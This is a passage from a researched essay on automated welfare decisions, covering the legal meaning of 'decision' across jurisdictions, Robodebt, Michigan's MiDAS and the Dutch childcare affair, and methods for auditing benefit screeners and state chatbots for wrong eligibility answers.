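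Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could draw clear, fair and consistent rules out of Article 22 for many realistic systems. The counterfactual test avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to pick out a single decision. In the housing example, a tester changes the shortlist and sees who gets a home. In the prescription example, she puts the missing costs back into the summary. Several steps can each decide the same claim to different extents, and the tester can report all of them.

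### A letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia considered what counts as a decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 the tax office told Mr Pintarich that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, spoke to both men, entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and sent the resulting letter without reading it.

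According to the letter of 8 December, the tax office agreed "to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and the figure included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already made its decision in 2014 and could not make another.

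All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that there had been no decision, because a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but Celantano had reached none about the interest because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

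Justices Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that this might look unfair, and that people might find it harder to rely on official letters. But they said that the facts were unusual and unlikely to recur often, that an agency would normally need evidence before it could disown a letter, and that this letter could be read in more than one way.

Justice Kerr dissented. The two-part test came from *Semunigus*, an immigration case in which nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, and the only question was whether his decision had become final. Kerr accepted that the test described how people usually decide things, but thought it might soon be "an artefact of the past" because Australian departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. He would have considered whether the official acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large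 would regard the result as a decision. Otherwise, he wrote, an agency could disown its letters by citing what its staff had privately thought. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

Kerr has the stronger argument, at least on the practical question, because a member of the public has only the letter to go on and can't know what the official was thinking. But his view did not prevail, and The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, reported that on 17 October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear an appeal. The Institute's commentator thought the argument about whether a decision existed was interesting but of practically no help in running a modern tax system. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out the two elements as the majority's requirements for a valid decision.

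Article 22, as applied in SCHUFA, protects people most when a process involves no human thought, and adding a human can remove that protection. Under the *Pintarich* majority's approach, however, a fully automated process may produce no decision at all. An agency that fully automated its refusals would therefore be most exposed to legal challenge in Germany and, unless a statute said otherwise, possibly least exposed in Australia. Some Australian statutes do say otherwise, such as a business names law Kerr cited, under which a computer's decision stands as the agency's own. The majority also accepted that their general statement might not suit every issue, so the case does not let agencies automate their refusals and then deny having made any decisions.

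Pintarich had a letter with his name on it, which is more than a claimant has when she reads a false "not eligible" on a screen. Kerr's reasoning would probably not help her, because he relied on an authorised official having an application in front of him.

### Which tools the rules cover

The EU's AI Act differs from both cases because it classifies systems before anyone has used them. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that one high-risk category is AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which depends largely on how the provider describes and markets it, so nobody first has to establish that a decision was made.

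Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, a provider that excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service doesn't avoid the high-risk classification if its examples or general presentation promote those uses. So if the provider of a benefits chatbot states in the small print that it does not assess eligibility, but invites people on its home page to type in their income and find out what they can get, the home page should count. The draft isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give the AI Act an authoritative interpretation.

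The Act exempts some systems in the listed categories, including those that carry out a narrow procedural task or a task preparatory to an assessment. The Commission's draft makes it difficult for agencies to exempt triage as preparatory, though they will be tempted to try because all sorting is preparatory in a sense. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly and withholds them from any component of a larger system if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Freshfields, another law firm, cites converting unstructured material into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that copies the figures from Carol's payslip into a form could therefore be exempt, while software that ranks her claim by its chance of success very likely is not. The Act also denies the exemption to any listed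 system that profiles people.

The Act covers only AI systems, and the European Commission notes that not all automated decision-making software qualifies. A screener built entirely from rules that people wrote may fall outside the Act, no matter how many eligible people it turns away. Hildebrandt warned in Jotwell in 2022 that defining AI to exclude such systems would leave gaps in people's protection.

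The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law adopted in May moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then. Systems that public authorities already use can have until 2 August 2030. However, since August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported for the financial sector that this duty was not delayed.

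Britain loosened its rule when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with new Articles 22A to 22D. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* sets out this change alongside the EU text. An organisation may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, provided that it tells people, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit claims involve. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging that must consider how far profiling produced the result. This test covers a caseworker who clicks without reading, but it applies only if there is a decision in the first place.

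In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety, including their access to important government services. "Principal basis" is closer to the counterfactual test than "solely" is, because an output can be the main reason for a refusal that a person signs. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't directly govern a tool that Missouri builds to sort its own SNAP claims.

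Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force for federal departments since 2019, covers advisory tools the most explicitly. It applies to systems that assist officials' judgement as well as those that replace it, when they are used in an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. Departments score each system's likely impact from one to four, and higher scores require stronger safeguards. However, a decision counts as administrative only if an authorised official makes it under legal powers.

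### An anonymous user and a wrong answer

Now take the case that these rules fit worst. A woman types her income into a benefits chatbot without giving her name. She is eligible. The reply tells her that she doesn't seem to qualify and that there is little point in applying, and she closes the page. The service keeps no conversations, no official has seen her question, and no application exists. Under the counterfactual test the reply decided her case if a better one would have led to a payment. The legal position, supposing in turn that she lived under each set of rules, looks roughly like this:

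| Rule | What brings a tool within it | This woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | An automated decision about an identifiable person, with a serious effect on her | Probably outside |
| *Pintarich* majority | An official's conclusion and an outward expression of it | Outside |
| EU AI Act | A system intended to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits | Tool inside from December 2027, if that is its purpose |
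| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision about an identifiable person, without meaningful human involvement | Probably outside |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output that is a principal basis for a decision or action with a serious effect | Arguable, for federal tools |
| Canada's directive | Use in an administrative decision or a related assessment | Probably outside |

Davis and Schwemer note that the GDPR doesn't cover an automated tool that needs no personal data. An income and an age with no name attached may not identify anyone. An internet address sometimes can, which reopens the argument that the GDPR applies. But in SCHUFA a bank drew strongly on the score, and here only the woman herself drew on the output. A lawyer for the agency would say that she was free to apply all along. She was, but so was everyone who left the Jamaica job centre without filing.

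The American wording refers to "actions" as well as decisions. This more naturally means the agency's own actions, though it might also cover a person's not applying. Canada's "related assessment" has to be related to an administrative decision. A chatbot's output about someone's eligibility could perhaps count as an assessment, but it doesn't meet that requirement because no administrative decision was made.

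Only the AI Act clearly covers the tool, because it regulates the system regardless of what happened to any one user. But it would do little for her. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to take a decision about them, so the lack of a decision rules out her claim here too. She does have the right to know that she was talking to a machine.

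This gives agencies a perverse incentive to keep no records and involve no officials. An agency takes on legal duties if it identifies its users, logs their questions and has an official look at some of the answers. It can mostly avoid those duties by doing none of this, and can fairly describe that as respect for privacy. It would be better to put the duty on the tool as a whole, as the AI Act does, than to make everyone log in, which would put some people off asking. The agency should also test the tool's answers with made-up claimants whose entitlement it already knows.

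### Would this make advice impossible?

A serious objection to the counterfactual test is that nearly all useful advice changes what people do. If influence makes advice a decision, then advice from a leaflet, a helpline or a charity volunteer is also a decision, and whoever gives it would owe the public written reasons and a right of appeal. Davis and Schwemer concede that a broader meaning of "decision" increases the number of decisions that organisations have to explain. To avoid these duties, an agency's lawyers would soon have the chatbot answer every question about eligibility with "please apply to find out". People like Carol, who need to be told about the age exemption, would be worse off.

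The objection succeeds against a rule that treated each reply as a formal refusal. Requiring a notice and a hearing for every answer on a website would be absurd, and the agency would have to identify everyone who asked a question. But the test measures how much a tool decides, so a public body can match its precautions to the result, as Canadian departments already do with their impact scores. A page stating the general income limit needs to be accurate and up to date, but a tool that considers one woman's circumstances and tells her not to bother applying needs considerably more precautions.

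It also makes sense to be much stricter about negative answers than positive ones. A caseworker will normally find out if a chatbot wrongly encourages someone to apply, but nobody will find out if it wrongly discourages someone, because that person won't apply. The tool could still give advice while being required to ask for every fact that might change a "no" before giving one, name the exceptions it hasn't checked, and put the application form next to the answer.

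Defenders of the objection can fairly answer that caution also hurts people. If the chatbot sends everyone to the form, some ineligible people will spend hours on a hopeless claim, and their files will slow the queue. In a place like Missouri, where staff couldn't keep up with the interviews they already had, eligible people could lose their benefits as a result. An agency therefore has to weigh false hope against false discouragement, and it can't do so by counting replies, because the two errors do different amounts of harm. A wasted application takes an afternoon and some staff time, while a lost claim can mean months without food money, so a tool would have to prevent a great many wasted applications to justify one lost claim. Setting that number means deciding whose time and money matter, and somebody with the authority to decide should write it down before the tool goes live. Otherwise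 whoever drafts the chatbot's instructions will make the choice, probably without noticing.

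## What Robodebt and other inquiries found

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government reclaimed welfare benefits it said it had overpaid. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The government first sent a person a letter that looked like a question, telling her that two records of her income did not match and asking her to check or explain this online. To apply the counterfactual test to that letter, we need to know what happened to people with the same real income who responded differently or not at all.

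Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The commission's *Report* (2023) draws on over 958,000 government documents and 115 witnesses. Her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

### From a tax record to a debt

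Australia pays unemployment benefits fortnightly. Claimants report what they earned in each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. By law, entitlement depends on a person's actual income in that fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing gets help when she needs it. The tax office holds the total an employer paid her over a longer period, which the employer may report as the whole financial year.

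The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, had compared these records for years. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) that the comparison produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and that staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required their employer to supply the pay details.

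In 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past years, with as little work by officers as possible. The budget package that contained the plan was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

The new process started with a letter telling the person to go online. If she did not respond, or agreed with the tax office's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period. It recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average was more than she could earn without losing benefit. The department then demanded repayment, often with a 10% "recovery fee". It could deduct the debt from her current benefit, use debt collectors or take her tax refund.

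This example uses an invented claimant, Tessa, and simplified benefit rules to show what averaging does. Tessa earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, $20,800 in all. Then her job ends. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100, so she correctly receives 13 × $500, or $6,500.

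Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her $20,800 that year, which averages $800 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Someone earning $800 would lose half of $700, or $350, from each payment, so the software calculates that the department overpaid Tessa by 13 × $350, or $4,550. With the $455 fee, she apparently owes $5,005, although everything she reported was true.

The mistake is to assume that Tessa earned the same amount every fortnight. The annual total and the arithmetic are right. If her employer had given the date the job ended, the software would have averaged her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. Averaging over the whole year would have been correct if she had earned $800 every fortnight and hidden it. The annual total would be the same in both cases, which is why officers used to ask for more detail before they raised a debt.

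### How the letter settled the outcome

What Tessa owes depends on what she does with the letter:

| What Tessa does | What the department demands |
|---|---|
| Ignores the letter, or never receives it | $4,550 plus the $455 fee |
| Confirms online that her annual pay was $20,800 | $4,550, plus the fee unless she gives a personal reason for the discrepancy |
| Enters her pay for each fortnight, and the department accepts it | Nothing |

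Her real earnings are the same in every row. She would have owed nothing if the letter had made the last response easy, but misunderstanding the letter or never seeing it could cost her $5,005. Although the letter only asked for information, how it was written and delivered could determine whether someone was left with a debt.

Early letters made the last response less likely by asking people to "confirm" their income information. In evidence to a Senate inquiry, published by the Parliament of Australia, the National Social Security Rights Network, a group of welfare lawyers, pointed out that the annual figure was usually correct. Some people therefore confirmed it, and others saw no need to reply. Glenn describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who accepted the figure because it was the right total for the year. The department gave him a debt of $3,777.43, then reduced it to zero after he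 complained.

Others never saw a letter, because the debts went back years and the department wrote to the last postal address or online account it had. Ms B was overseas when her letters went to her parents' house, where she had not lived for years. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

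People who did respond had to disprove the alleged debt with documents they might not have. When the scheme began, Human Services advised people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but its letters covered work up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed. The department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, but under Robodebt it stopped using them and left claimants, who had no such powers, to get the records themselves.

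Ms H's case is the clearest. She had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record covered the whole year, and the department demanded $5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and an employment contract, and tried and failed to get payslips from a business that had changed hands several times. A debt collection agency wrote to her. The department's own file showed that Centrelink had phoned the employer in December 2010 and confirmed the date she left. The department reduced her debt to zero in January 2017.

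Glenn gives before-and-after figures for five people, including Mr S, Ms B and Ms H. Their debts totalled $16,211.04 at first and $1,209.79 after staff looked at their actual earnings, a fall of about 93%. These people had strong enough grievances to complain, so the percentage can't be reliably applied to everyone else. Their cases do show how large the errors could be, and that ordinary staff could find them when given the evidence.

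### What staff had to do

The expected savings depended on people not contacting staff. According to the Royal Commission, the designers took advice on "behavioural insights" and then deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Glenn found that the number was missing from letters sent before 20 January 2017. The online system did include it, but he thought it was hard to find there, and people who couldn't log in couldn't see it.

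Compliance officers also had instructions to direct people online. Many of the records Glenn saw included the note "if customer contacts please refer them to their online account". Managers had told front-line staff to pass anyone in difficulty to the compliance helpline, but that often didn't happen. One man, Mr R, said he rang to ask for an appointment and was told that if he came to an office, staff would point him to a computer and leave him to use it on his own.

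Some officers who saw a mistake could not easily correct it. A long-serving Centrelink worker reported in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. Her account appears in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. Her account fits what happened to Ms H, whose employer had supplied the evidence needed.

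Nobody compared letters with and without the phone number, so we don't know how many debts the omission caused. Glenn thought the omission probably sent more people to Centrelink's offices and general phone lines, where waits were long and staff often couldn't explain the debts. The department eventually still had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that these recruits lacked the expertise for the work.

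### The warnings and what became of them

In late 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, asked its own lawyers about the idea, and they doubted that averaging was lawful. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation, and he told them to develop it with that in mind. By March the paper for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that the way income was assessed would not change and that no legislation was needed.

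The pilot results were a further warning. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme went the same way, about 60% of the reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. But senior managers judged the scheme by completed reviews and savings, and by those measures it was doing very well. Their briefings to the minister during 2016 reported its success and left out staff concerns.

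Public complaints peaked over the Christmas holidays, when newspapers were full of stories about people who had received false debts. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, to explain the flaw in averaging. When a journalist sent over the Centrelink worker's warnings in January, Tudge dictated a reply in under 15 minutes that did not address the false debts.

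The Ombudsman's investigation was the best chance to stop the scheme. Social Services first gave his office new legal advice that supported the scheme and withheld the 2014 advice that cast doubt on it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process. In his April 2017 report, he criticised the letters, the helpline and the burden on claimants, but found the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. Ministers quoted the report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

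Glenn also addressed a kind of statistic that anyone judging a triage tool is likely to meet. About 20% of the people who got a letter turned out to have no debt once they had explained the discrepancy. Critics called this the error rate. Glenn disagreed, because asking about a discrepancy is not an error. He was right, but the figure wasn't reassuring, because it counts only the people who cleared themselves. It leaves out anyone among the other 80% who had a false debt but stayed silent or gave up. Glenn asked whether the department had estimated how many debts were too high. It had not, and he suggested that it test a sizeable sample.

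Some people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed each ruling in that case but kept using averaging for everyone else. Contrary to its own rules, it neither appealed the rulings nor told Social Services about them. Other claimants couldn't learn from the rulings either, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version.

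Two women's cases in the Federal Court finally forced the government to act. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped raising such debts that November. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion.

### Where matters stand in 2026

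The Royal Commission kept one chapter sealed because it referred individuals for investigation. The government released it in 2026, after the last investigation ended. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek explain in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that Commissioner Holmes had wanted to avoid prejudicing any court case.

The chapter referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services who were working on the 2015 Cabinet paper. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, who later became prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the NACC attributed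 his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions to investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement that will share $475 million among about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The payments average $3,800 each and are on top of the refunds and an earlier settlement of $112 million. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Legislation to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests was going to parliament in September, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

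Progress on preventing a repeat has been slow. Holmes recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules. She also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its fairness and usability. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all her recommendations in full or in principle, but committed only to consider acting on these two. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025.

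By September 2026 Australia had neither the framework nor the monitoring body. That month Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to create both, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill and is still consulting on its own safeguards.

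Official drafting guidance has since become stricter. In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel has told departments since March that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. Parliament can supply that authority. In a comment, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised a government bill that would let software decide disabled people's support needs and access to funding, while leaving the protections to later guidance.

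The monitoring body could be more useful than the framework to people whom a chatbot discourages from applying and who have no decision to appeal. It would examine a system's effects and usability without anyone having to complain first.

### What carries over to an advisory tool

Robodebt simply divided one number by another, though people often cite it in arguments about AI. A language model can invent a rule or give two different answers to the same question, and Robodebt provides no evidence about either fault. The scheme also pursued existing and former recipients, whereas Carol has never received SNAP. She can't receive a demand for repayment, but she could lose money she hasn't yet claimed.

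The difference also affects what investigators can find. Robodebt's victims received letters demanding specific sums, some were pursued by debt collectors, and the department had a record of every victim. This evidence made a class action possible. A chatbot that discourages eligible people from seeking help could do comparable damage for years without leaving such a record.

Robodebt is strong evidence on three design choices that don't depend on the technology. The first is the default, or what happens when a person doesn't respond. The second is the channel, since people who could not use the website had trouble finding anyone who would help. The third is the burden of proof, which Robodebt moved from a department with legal powers to claimants with only their old payslips. All three also arise in a new claim. If Carol leaves a screener half finished, no application exists. If it requires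 six months of medical receipts before giving a result, she has to prove her eligibility before anyone has agreed to consider it.

### Michigan's fraud questionnaires

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and treated a claimant's failure to respond as evidence of fraud. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with employers' records. The software was supposed to flag discrepancies and send the claimant questions about them. A federal appeals court described the process, based on the claimants' account, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

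MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking when her benefits ended. She had ten days to reply. One question was whether she had intentionally provided false information to get benefits. If she didn't answer, or chose an answer that the designers associated with fraud, the system issued a finding of fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt did over fortnights, so some of the discrepancies were not real.

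Fraud requires intent, and an unread questionnaire in an old account is not evidence of it. The agency could still demand repayment of the benefit, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when their tax refund didn't arrive.

The agency itself later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Of these, 40,195 were made by computer without staff involvement, and the agency concluded that 85% of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and the agency found that 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure the value of human review. But the 44% error rate does show that an agency can't assume that adding a person to the process will solve the problem.

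In *Cahoo* the court held that the claimants had adequately alleged that officials violated their right to due process. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state itself for damages over such a violation. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. Neither ruling followed a full trial of how MiDAS worked, and the best evidence against the system remains the agency's own review.

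### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, automation played a smaller role. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model trained on past cases to score parents' applications for childcare allowance. This model was separate from SyRI, the fraud-detection programme that a Dutch court stopped in 2020. It only chose whom to check, and an official then examined the file. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no explanation for a high score.

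Being chosen could be ruinous. Until October 2019 the authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing. In a hypothetical case, a parent who received €8,000 and was supposed to pay €500 of the childcare bill herself, but could prove paying only €400, might have to repay the whole €8,000. The authority also stopped payments while it investigated, demanded documents that parents had sometimes already sent, and denied many of them a payment plan because it considered them culpable.

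So the effect of the sorting depended on what a check did to an honest family. If a check had meant a friendly phone call, the model would have mattered much less. But suppose there are two groups of 10,000 entitled parents, and the model sends 300 from one group and 100 from the other for checking. If one in five of those checked can't produce perfect paperwork, 60 families in the first group lose the allowance and 20 in the second. This happens even though the official applies the same standard to everyone she sees, because she only sees the people the model selected.

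In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Britain's Home Office also used nationality in a tool for sorting visa applications until 2020.

The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims of the wider affair. That total is a poor measure of the model's effect, because it includes many whom officials pursued for other reasons, such as using a childminding agency that was under suspicion. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed the harsh law and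 the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned the following month.

Of these systems, a model that selects people for checks is probably the closest to the sorting tools benefits offices now use. The Dutch case is good evidence that such a tool can do harm without refusing anyone. It is weaker evidence of how much harm, because nobody has cleanly separated the harm caused by the model from the harm caused by the law and the officials.

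### Warning signs

We know about these three schemes because they went badly wrong and somebody investigated. That means we can't use them to estimate how often a tool with the same features does harm, and a tool with several of those features may turn out to be harmless. The signs below, which did not all appear in every case, are reasons to look more closely.

- Silence produces a result, and the result favours the agency. In Australia it produced a debt and in Michigan a finding of fraud. An evaluator can check this in minutes by leaving a question blank or letting a deadline pass on a test account.
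- People don't know what their answer will be used for. Mr S confirmed a true figure and got a false debt. Ask a few users what they think will happen after they press the button, and compare that with what does happen.
- The claimant must supply evidence that the agency already has or could get more easily. Ms H's leaving date was in the department's own records. In Indiana, too, automated welfare offices closed cases over missing documents.
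- Getting hold of a person is difficult, or the person sends you back to the machine. Look at the notes and scripts that staff see as well as the official policy, because Robodebt's policy offered a helpline.
- Staff don't know why the tool flagged a case, or lack the authority to correct it. Dutch officials saw only that the risk was high.
- Managers count cases processed or money saved, and nobody has checked a random sample of results. A low rate of successful complaints is no substitute, since it leaves out everyone who gave up.
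- The agency corrects mistakes only for people who complain. When a tribunal ruled against averaging, Human Services fixed that person's debt and sent the same letter to the next one. Ask for the last ten cases the agency lost or conceded, and find out whether it changed the system after any of them.

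## Testing what the tool tells people

An agency doesn't have to wait for complaints to find out whether its tool turns eligible people away. It can enter descriptions of people whose eligibility it already knows and record the tool's answers. Outsiders can do the same if the tool is open to the public. Escher and Banovic (2020) provide a good method to copy in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, where they tested "Do I Qualify?", a screener on Pennsylvania's benefits website.

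### An audit in four steps

The website's home page had two large buttons, "Apply Now" and "Do I Qualify?". The second led to a short questionnaire that predicted whether a household could get SNAP, health coverage, cash assistance, subsidised child care, and free or cheaper school meals. Pennsylvania refused to release the code, so Escher and Banovic tested the live site in September 2019.

They first built realistic households using the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The survey records most of what the screener asked about, so they took real Pennsylvania households from it and estimated four missing facts, such as savings, from other sources. Implausible inputs, such as a person aged 150, can help a programmer find bugs, but an auditor needs realistic households to estimate how many ordinary families get a wrong answer.

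A script then answered the questions, clicked through the pages and saved the results for 68,983 households. It used at most ten connections at once and stopped whenever the site slowed down, so that it wouldn't disrupt the site for people who needed help.

Next, a researcher with degrees in law and computer science read hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals and wrote the rules for each benefit as a short program, which served as the answer key. This is the hardest step, partly because official manuals can be wrong too. Pennsylvania's cash assistance manual still described a payment that the state had abolished the month before. Where the screener's questions didn't settle a case, the auditors wrote a strict and a generous version of the rules and reported both.

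A language model can draft such a program, and Digital Government Hub describes experiments in which several models translated the SNAP and Medicaid rules of seven states into code. Someone with legal training should still check the draft, because a mistake in the key can make a correct tool look wrong or hide a tool's errors. Lawyers' work needs checking as well. Government attorneys spent months listing every state's unemployment insurance requirements by hand, but *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which uses the list to test AI research tools, calls it only "ostensible ground truth".

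Finally, Escher and Banovic compared the screener's answers with the key. They counted false "not eligible" answers separately from false "eligible" ones. Then they looked at what the wrongly rejected households had in common, which usually pointed to the rule the screener had got wrong.

### What the screener got wrong

The screener classified all 68,983 households as ineligible for subsidised child care. Under the strict version of the rules, 3,198 of them were eligible. Under a looser version, which included families with a parent at home who might work if child care were affordable, 4,641 were. To check that their script hadn't caused the error, the auditors entered ten of the eligible families by hand, and the screener classified all ten as ineligible.

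For SNAP, the screener accepted 21,071 households, while 21,568 were eligible under the strict key and 26,945 under the generous key. So it wrongly rejected between 497 and 5,874 eligible households. The range is wide because the screener didn't ask about many of the costs that SNAP deducts from income. Carol's eligibility depends on such deductions, so an audit that used only the strict key could have missed people like her.

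One family the screener rejected had two parents who earned $39,000 a year between them, a 16-year-old son who earned $5,000, and an 11-year-old. The income limit for four people was $41,200. Pennsylvania ignores the wages of a schoolchild under 18 who lives with a parent, so only the parents' $39,000 counted and the family qualified. When a researcher entered the same family with the son's wages at zero, the result changed to eligible, so the screener had evidently been adding his wages to his parents' and getting $44,000.

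Other errors affected particular groups. Grandparents raising grandchildren can get cash assistance even if their own income is too high, but the screener rejected them. Foster children automatically qualify for free school meals, but the screener had no question about foster status and rejected 16 families as a result.

It also made the opposite mistake, accepting 939 households for school meals that were ineligible according to the key, including a family of five with an income of $828,500. It classified almost everyone as eligible for health coverage, rejecting just 380 households. The screener was far too strict about child care and far too generous about school meals, which suggests that nobody had decided how cautious it should be.

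These are counts of test households. They show how often the screener would go wrong for a cross-section of Pennsylvania, but not how many families used it or how many gave up on a benefit afterwards.

### Why nobody had noticed

A parent whom the screener wrongly found ineligible for child care had no official decision to appeal, just as Carol had none after a discouraging chat. Escher and Banovic add that screeners that promise confidentiality erase what people enter, so the agency has no record of the screeners' answers to check.

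She was also unlikely to suspect a mistake. To challenge the answer, she would have needed to know the child care rules, which is what she was trying to find out. Even if she had suspected a mistake, she had only her own result and couldn't see that the screener was giving everybody the same answer. The agency probably couldn't see it either, because a wrong "no" doesn't crash the screener or produce an error message.

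The audit provided the missing evidence. Anyone who doubted it could re-enter one of the families' details and see the screener give the wrong answer. Grandparents could also learn that the screener was rejecting them as a group, and complain together.

This method works for rules with a definite answer, such as an income limit, and less well for rules that need judgement, such as whether someone had a good reason to quit a job. Auditors can't extend it to full applications without the agency's cooperation, because filing a false application is fraud. Federal poverty guidelines change every year, and many income limits change with them, so an agency should repeat the audit at least once a year.

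### What state chatbots tell the unemployed

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, searched state websites for chatbots that people might ask about unemployment insurance, and found them in 25 states. They asked the chatbots how to file a claim, what documents to have ready, and whether someone who quits over health problems can qualify. Fourteen chatbots gave a helpful answer about filing, eight about documents, and six about quitting over health problems.

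Most of these chatbots matched the question to a stock reply, and some matched it badly. When asked about documents, New Jersey's chatbot replied that federal pandemic benefits had ended. Someone who had just lost her job might conclude there was nothing left to claim.

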